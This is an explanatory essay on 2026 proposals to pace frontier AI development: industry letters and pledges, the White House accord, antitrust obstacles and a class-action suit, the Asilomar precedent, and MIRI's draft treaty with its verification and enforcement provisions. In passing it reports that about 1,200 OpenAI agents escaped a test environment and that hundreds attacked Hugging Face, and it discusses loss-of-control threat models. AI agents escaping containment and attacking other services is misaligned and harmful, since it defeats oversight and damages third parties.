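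The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but they agreed on less than one might expect from so many names. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them published alongside the letter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supports the letter but notes that it calls for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

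In a letter of 4 September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three American state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing arrangement immediately.

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. One reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. The other was that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each frontier company would permanently host outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

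Competing companies could agree to checkpoints in development. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue work on it. Companies could also agree to cap their training compute, restrict certain kinds of training runs, or limit how far AI systems may improve other AI systems.

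Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable. As Infobae points out, this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow it down. Companies would still need some such access to enforce a later limit on each other.

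The other chief executives replied the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorses the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much weaker limit, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

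### What can evaluators see?

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, doubts that anyone could verify a limit on the rate of progress. Amodei compares a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement to the SALT agreements, but those agreements limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Nobody has an instrument that measures self-improvement. Evaluators inside a company would know more than a satellite could show, since they could examine its training runs and ask its researchers how much of the work AI was doing. The companies would still have to agree on what to measure, and Amodei concedes that they might find ways around limits on inputs.

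Companies have also struggled to provide the access they promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that they have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. This is a commercial version of the transparency-security trade-off, because an evaluator who works at several companies could carry valuable ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

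Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they check. Amodei suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A rival company might reasonably want a say in choosing the evaluator because of this connection, even though the connection does not show that METR's findings are wrong.

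### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses the administration's preferred term for AI in general. Each company promises four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** on its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any attempt by a model to break into other systems.
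- **An internal team** that confirms the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives all their reports.

The accord does not limit what a company may build. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to test.

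On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for some of these promises, CNA reports. By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, though not whether the auditor found anything.

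| | What it restricts | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's pledge, 2023–26** | Development without adequate safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism |
| **Coordinated pausing** | Work related to a dangerous capability, at all participating companies | The developers or a shared auditor | Public pressure; legal penalties if it becomes law |
| **Employees' letter** | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nothing to breach |
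| **Embedded evaluators** | No limit on development | Outsiders working inside the company | They can publish what they find |
| **Amodei's limits between companies** | The rate of progress | Embedded evaluators | Publicity, unless governments make the limits law |
| **White House accord** | No limit on development; companies must have controls | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board | No legal penalty |

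Of the 2026 measures in the table, only Amodei's limits on the rate of progress would have companies restrict each other's development. Those limits are also the most likely to be illegal in the United States.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which the Supreme Court reads as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

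An agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the joint research much more favourably, but the research would do much less to stop a race.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that competitors may not defend an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. AI companies could answer that safety standards benefit competition by making a better product, but this is easier to argue for a shared test than for a cap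 on training compute.

An older case shows why antitrust enforcers are suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Their cooperation had looked public-spirited, but it meant each could safely hold back, knowing that the others would too.

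The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a narrower law in 1984, gives some joint research limited protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge a genuine research venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the authorities in time, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. AI companies could therefore use the act to build a shared safety laboratory, but probably not to protect a promise to slow their own projects.

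Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and an unlawful slowdown makes the service worth 5% less. They lose $12 each, or $120 million together, and the court would award three times that, $360 million. Any one company in the agreement could have to pay the whole sum. Large AI developers could afford this, but a court could also order them to end the agreement.

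Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so a company that broke an unlawful pacing agreement would owe the others nothing.

Companies can sometimes hold each other to an agreement without courts, as price-fixing cartels do. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year. It also found that new competitors and changing conditions threaten cartels more than cheating does. But a cartel's members profit directly from higher prices, while the members of a pacing agreement produce safety that other companies can benefit from without contributing.

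### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this made the subscriptions worth less. They ask for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

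Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

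The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", a phrase quoted in The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. But a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals.

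The plaintiffs' case is difficult because endorsing an essay does not amount to agreeing to a limit. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs in such cases have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Altman promised to admit evaluators, and Musk did not expect research to slow. Lehane's talks might have gone further, but he described them as being about safety. The complaint also cites the employees' July letter, but since the 1960s the courts have generally protected joint appeals to the government, even by competitors. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement made the products worse.

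The companies did not immediately respond when the suit became public. A federal class action usually takes months to reach a first ruling on whether it can go ahead, and until then the claims are only allegations. The suit can still discourage agreements before then, because a company's lawyers now have to assume that any public promise to match a rival's restraint may be cited in a complaint.

### Exemption, existing law or cartel?

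Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver. He writes that the government would have to permit the companies' discussions but would not have to join them. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to put an exemption for AI into the annual defence bill. The case for an exemption is that antitrust law punishes the restraint most likely to work, an agreement between rivals. If each company expects the others to keep racing, a law that forbids them to promise otherwise keeps them all racing.

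Others think existing law is enough. Lehane thought companies did not need a waiver to discuss safety. Several antitrust experts cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that American authorities had already said companies may share cybersecurity information. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to pass an exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

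These two groups often have different activities in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to. Companies can probably exchange information about dangerous incidents or develop a common test under existing law. A joint cap on training compute is much riskier, and guidance would not remove that risk. The Justice Department can state what it intends to do in a business review letter, but the letter does not stop the companies' customers from suing. Companies that wanted a secure right to limit each other's development would need an act of Congress, or a regulation that imposed the limit on all of them.

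A third group sees an attempt to form a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust authorities, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

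Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a company could gain from a rule that also costs it money. Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to require them of its competitors. If compliance costs $50 million a year, for instance, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends half. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The effect would be small if the rule covered only companies training frontier models, which already spend heavily, but the rule could still deter newcomers from training them.

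Amodei says the most effective way to pace AI is to regulate every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. This fits the cartel theory, but a sincere advocate of restraint would want it too, because a company outside the limit could free-ride. The details of a rule are better evidence of motive. A cartel would want a limit that burdens newcomers most, leaves its members in charge and has no end date. A proposal that restricted the leading companies first and gave outsiders a say would be harder to explain as self-interest.

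The Trump administration has sided with the sceptics. By 7 October it was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The White House accord invites the signatories to meet regularly and set standards, but it is not a statute and cannot protect them from private lawsuits.

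### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists once held back part of their own field. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that could copy itself in a cell. Some of the signatories used the technique, so they were postponing their own experiments. The AI employees' letter of 2026, by contrast, did not commit its signatories to stop anything.

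About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and researchers would still not do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. Laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose their grants.

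Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, but no breach came to light. The agreement was easy to keep in some respects, because it covered only a few experiments, lasted about seven months, and scientists knew from the start that they would meet to reconsider it. They also earned recognition by publishing, so to benefit from a forbidden experiment they would have had to reveal it. Berg (2008), in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured*, stressed that most of the researchers worked for public institutions and could speak freely. He thought the same approach would be harder once many scientists worked for companies.

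Later events support him. Genentech, founded in 1976 to exploit the technique, and several university teams were soon competing to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they had misunderstood its status, and they destroyed the material and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in an unapproved treatment of two patients abroad, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. Voluntary restraint had lasted for a few months, but the NIH, as a funder, could punish breaches of the longer-term rules. It also relaxed those rules from the late 1970s, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared.

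AI companies have few of the biologists' advantages. They sell what they develop, they keep their best methods secret, and a firm could break an agreement and profit for months without publishing anything. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the biologists were making public policy in private, and Gomez makes a similar objection to the AI companies' plans.

The US government could play the NIH's part, since it already has power over things AI companies want. Fortune reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns. These measures affected the release of finished models, so limiting training would require further powers. The White House accord uses none of this leverage. An American law could extend a limit to every frontier developer in the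 country, but the leading American companies would still worry about competitors in China.

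## What would states have to agree to in order to limit AI development?

Limiting both American and Chinese developers would require an agreement between their governments. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. Member states would stop training more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but could keep using the models they already had.

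### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council and could later admit others. The council would act only by consensus, so either country could block a decision. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, coordinate inspections and decide which research was too dangerous. In an emergency the head could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

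Other members would have much less influence. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed to it. India or France would therefore be joining a treaty that the United States and China could rewrite without them. The MIRI team accepts this inequality because no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and because a small council can respond faster to changes in the technology. Council members would at least pay for the coalition's regular budget.

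Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. One proposal is to copy nuclear practice. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### What members could still train

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP.

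| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned |
| **Above 10²³ FLOP, if it is further training of an existing model** | Banned |
| **Above 10²² FLOP, up to those limits** | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| **Up to 10²² FLOP** | No approval needed |

For a training run that needs approval, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. Either country's officials could therefore stop a company in the other country from training a model far smaller than today's best. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

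The ban would start below the amount of computation that developers had already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Those models would stay in use, but nobody could train a replacement of the same size. The team chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

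Limits on hardware would make the training limits harder to evade. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at full speed, 16 of these chips can do 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴. Anyone trying to reach 10²⁴ sooner in secret would have to hide a larger cluster or link many small ones.

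Inspectors would check what the declared chips were doing, using methods like those described earlier. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chip factories would also be monitored, and the council could cap their yearly output so that no member could stockpile chips and then leave.

### Why the limits extend to research

A fixed limit would loosen quickly as methods improve. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On this trend, a run within the 10²⁴ limit can already produce a model that would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations when the draft appeared. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but ordinary home computers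 would eventually be powerful enough to matter.

The draft would therefore restrict research on four subjects: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, the manufacture of AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would allow some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, and would have to punish anyone who did it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

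If these rules cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to, say, 1.3, the same erosion would take about 17 years instead of four. A single discovery could still undo much of that delay. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Democracies would find the research limits especially hard to accept. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen creates it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. Objections to secrecy would be stronger for AI research, which is a much larger field than nuclear weapons research and has far more civilian uses.

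The draft also depends on the difference between training a model and using one. In 2025 the team thought that existing models could do little by themselves to bring superintelligence closer, and that members could therefore safely keep running them. It warned that if AI automated much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models too. In his September essay, Amodei gave the start of this automation as a reason for slowing down, so a treaty signed now would probably need those more intrusive controls.

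### What happens after a breach

A member that suspected a breach would first ask the accused state for an explanation, due within five days. It could then ask the council to approve an inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. If the council found a breach, it could order extra monitoring, make that state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, including force.

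These procedures would be much weaker against the United States and China than against anyone else. Because the council acts by consensus, either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. To make up for this, both would run their own intelligence efforts with full access to the technical body's information. Any member could also act on "credible evidence" of a serious breach and answer to the council later. In a dispute between the United States and China, each would therefore judge the other and choose its own response, as it would without a treaty, but with better information.

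The draft makes such a dispute more dangerous by defining any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The response must still be necessary and proportionate, but a company that went slightly over the limits could give other members an argument for using force against its country.

A member could leave because of "extraordinary events" after twelve months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. This requirement would stop a member from using the notice period to prepare for a race. But it would also make leaving almost useless to a member that feared an outsider was catching up, so a cautious government might refuse to join.

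### An alliance against a common threat

Much of the draft agreement's wording comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a wartime alliance is a better model. A non-proliferation agreement keeps a technology from spreading beyond those who already have it, whereas the draft would stop everyone from building superintelligence, including the United States and China.

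The alliance model also helps explain why rivals might cooperate. Britain and the United States fought Germany alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Wartime allies also accept enormous costs. The Second World War took more than 40% of American output at its peak, though MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost far less. Allies also plan for what comes after the threat, as when the Allies designed the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods in 1944. MIRI wants members to use the halt to make superintelligence safe rather than keep the limits forever.

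These examples better explain why rivals might join a coalition than why they would stay in it. By MIRI's dates, the seven alliances it lists lasted between two and ten years, while the halt might have to last for decades. MIRI also concedes that superintelligence is not an external enemy like a hostile state. The leading members of an AI coalition could build it themselves, and might hope to profit from it. Even if they saw themselves as allies, they would need inspections like those in an arms control treaty.

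### Sharing, capping or pooling the technology

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify agreements by who enforces them and whether they govern a technology's development, spread or use. They think an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be a necessary foundation for governing AI. A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it and stop others from getting it. In return, other countries might get access to finished models over the internet.

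This arrangement requires little of the great powers, which would not have to open their laboratories to one another. It also has the strongest historical record of the options. But the powers could keep racing one another, so the arrangement would be enough only if that race became less dangerous as AI improved. Exporting countries also tend to loosen their controls when the threat seems to fade. After the Cold War, Western countries replaced their strict controls on sales to communist countries with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

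Under *technology caps*, states would accept a common ceiling on development and enforce it themselves. Under what Emery-Xu and colleagues call *international verification*, an international body can control development, for instance by refusing permission for a large training run. The MIRI draft combines the two, since its technical body could pause a run but states would punish a breach. It takes its export controls on outsiders from non-proliferation.

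Caps would cover more of the danger, but they could also hold back the leader while others caught up. If the agreement then collapsed, several countries might be close to dangerous AI instead of one, and each would be tempted to cut corners on safety. This objection applies less to the MIRI draft because its ban starts below the level of existing models, so a country that was behind could not lawfully catch up by training more advanced ones.

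An *international monopoly* would give one body sole control of the most advanced AI. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody else had the essential chips, rather than judge how each owner used them. The precedent is the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, in which American officials and scientists proposed an international authority to control nuclear materials, starting with the uranium mines. They had concluded that inspection alone could never make rival states feel secure.

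In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to disarm first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

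The two sides could not agree on which of them would be vulnerable during the transition. The Soviets would have had to stop their programme while the United States was still armed, and the Americans would have had to disarm before they could trust the inspections. President Truman also insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, so he had little reason to compromise. An AI monopoly would face the same difficulty if one country had a large lead and expected to keep it.

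Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting the monopoly's data centres where any major power could destroy them. This would reassure a state that feared a rival might take over the project, but it would also let one hostile government end the project for everyone.

### A promise not to use an advantage

The United States could also try to reassure its rivals without limiting its own development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how it could promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival that expected American AI to leave it defenceless might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. A credible promise would make such an attack less likely, which would benefit the United States too.

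Promises like this are hard to believe. Powerful AI might make the United States so strong that the usual penalties for breaking its word no longer mattered. The leaders who made the promise could also change their minds or lose office.

Making a sacrifice to show good intentions would not solve the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a war is worth 10 to a peaceful American government. An aggressive government would gain that 10 and another 50 from dominating its rivals later. If the United States gave up 9 to show its good intentions, this would prove nothing, because an aggressive government would give up 9 too. A penalty for breaking the promise would work only if it exceeded the 50 gained from domination. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit assets it would lose if it broke its word, but they doubt that any deposit could be large enough.

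American companies could also build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would have to confirm that no secret models existed, which could require tracking large amounts of American computing power, much as a treaty would.

Partial reassurance may be enough if a rival is already unsure of the danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then abuse the advantage. Multiplying these gives an overall danger of 10%. If American promises cut the last figure to 20%, the danger falls to 5%. That would prevent a war if China was willing to fight only over a danger above, say, 7%.

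Restraint would require the United States to give up much less than a treaty would, but it addresses only the fear of conquest. The makers' promises about how to use an AI system would not protect anyone if the system escaped their control.

| | What the great powers give up | What other states give up | Inspection of the great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-proliferation with norms of use** | Some uses of AI and some exports | Their own advanced AI | Little |
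| **Technology caps** | AI above the ceiling | The same | Extensive |
| **International monopoly** | Their own frontier projects and control of key inputs | The same | Less than under caps |
| **MIRI draft** | New frontier models and the research behind them | The same, with little say over amendments | Extensive, including access to code and data |
| **American restraint** | The United States gives up using AI to threaten rivals' survival | Nothing | Little for a promise, extensive for a guarantee |

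### What a halt would cost

The MIRI team acknowledges that its treaty would delay the benefits of AI, give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets, but the team doesn't quantify the delayed benefits.

About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented 5% of these deaths, 30 million more people would die. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, so the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the delayed advances would have prevented half of all deaths, the halt would have to lower the chance by 3.7 points. This calculation leaves out lost income, which counts against the halt, and future generations, which count in favour of preventing extinction.

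However high the risk of extinction is, the halt is justified only if the treaty reduces that risk. Suppose the risk is 10% and a treaty that held would eliminate it, but the treaty has only a one-in-five chance of holding. If a failed treaty left the risk unchanged, signing one would reduce the risk by two percentage points. That would justify the halt under the first assumption about medicine but not under the second.

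In 2025 the team estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under the treaty, American companies could keep using their better models but could no longer extend their lead, and China would have an equal vote on any future rules. If AI is about to speed up its own development, even a six-month lead could become decisive, which would make the United States more reluctant to give it up and China more anxious about it.

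AI companies would still earn money from their existing models, but investors who had paid for future ones would lose money. Owners could also keep their chips if they moved them to monitored buildings. If the American government seized chips from owners who refused, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. At 2025 prices, a million H100 chips would cost about $31 billion.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

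The MIRI team does not expect governments to sign its treaty soon, so it describes six possible stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and run trial inspections. The treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. Members would use the last two to solve the safety problems and then build superintelligence carefully.

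The United States and China have taken only a few of the early steps. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The U.S. government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel can help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. Trump and Xi announced no arms control talks when they met again in Shenzhen in November.

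Both governments have rejected a slowdown. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

MIRI points out that policies often lack political support until a crisis or a public campaign suddenly supplies it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looked like such a crisis. In the following months, governments produced the incident channel, the dialogue and the voluntary White House accord, but they did not limit AI development. A more serious incident might lead them to do so, though it could also convince each government that it must stay ahead.

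### Is a treaty riskier than a race?

A treaty could fail suddenly. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it must catch cheats in time and leave its members no worse off than before if it falls apart. The MIRI draft would leave existing chips intact, so a member that openly broke the treaty could start a large training run quickly. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the AI benefits they already had. The MIRI team thinks strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the limits would make destruction unnecessary.

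Critics can also question how likely the catastrophe is. The team often bases its arguments on a 10% chance of human extinction. In a 2023 survey it cites, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task. Serious concern is therefore common among experts, but most respondents put the chance below 10%.

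Others would rely on better defences, or pause briefly and use AI to help make AI safe. The team replies that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. It also doubts that an AI system capable of solving the safety problem could be trusted before that problem was solved. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that a halt has to last decades. The team concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

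The case against racing is that it leaves no time to correct mistakes. A country trying to stay ahead has to take risks before it understands them, and it may still be overtaken or provoke a war, as Rendall and colleagues warn. Governments can renegotiate a treaty that proves too strict, but they may be unable to recover from losing control of a superintelligence. Waiting also makes a treaty harder to verify, because there will be more chips to find, better methods for using them and perhaps more secret data centres.

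This argument is strongest if a failed treaty would only return its members to the race they would have run anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues' worry about rivals kept close together suggests that a failed treaty might leave them in a worse race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% in a race, 2% under a treaty that holds, and 15% if a treaty collapses. Signing is then safer only if the treaty has more than about a 38% chance of holding. The early stages of MIRI's plan would help governments estimate that chance, because they could see whether the other side kept its smaller promises before giving up anything they could not easily get back.

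## Can a binding coalition avoid being tyrannical?

The MIRI draft would let two governments rewrite the rules for every other member and would give inspectors access to developers' code and data. People who fear a reckless AI project might accept these powers, but they would still want to know what would stop the coalition from using them for other ends, and who could hold it accountable if it did.

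### Power that nobody controls

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2016) calls the underlying problem domination. By his definition, one party dominates another when it can deliberately interfere in the other's choices without the other's permission or control, for example by removing an option, penalizing it or lying about it. Having this power counts as domination even if nobody uses it. A kindly colonial governor still dominates the people he rules, because their good treatment depends on his staying kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes freedom from such arbitrary power as the paramount value of the modern republican school, to which Pettit belongs.

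Tyranny here means severe domination, a power over people's basic choices that they can neither contest nor end. Interference that people control is not domination. A state that admits inspectors is constrained but not dominated if it helped to write the rules and can later change them or withdraw. A coalition could therefore be very strict without being tyrannical, as long as its members keep this kind of control.

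A coalition's staff and governing council could dominate a member, for instance by inventing a breach to search its laboratories. Pettit lists international agencies among the bodies that could dominate states. But an article in E-International Relations describes him as ambivalent, because he also thinks states can control these agencies quite effectively, and he worries that the agencies cannot restrain stronger states.

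Strong members could dominate weak ones. Pettit suggests a "straight-talk test", which is met when representatives of different countries can deal frankly with one another, and none has to plead or can give orders. The MIRI draft would probably not meet this test for weaker members.

Governments could also dominate their own citizens by using the treaty as a reason to monitor researchers and forbid publications. Pettit's test for citizens is whether those who lose from a decision can regard it as tough luck, which they can if it comes from a process that citizens jointly control, but not if it reflects a hostile or partial will. A physicist might regard it as tough luck if her project fails a published safety rule, but not if it is banned because she criticised a minister.

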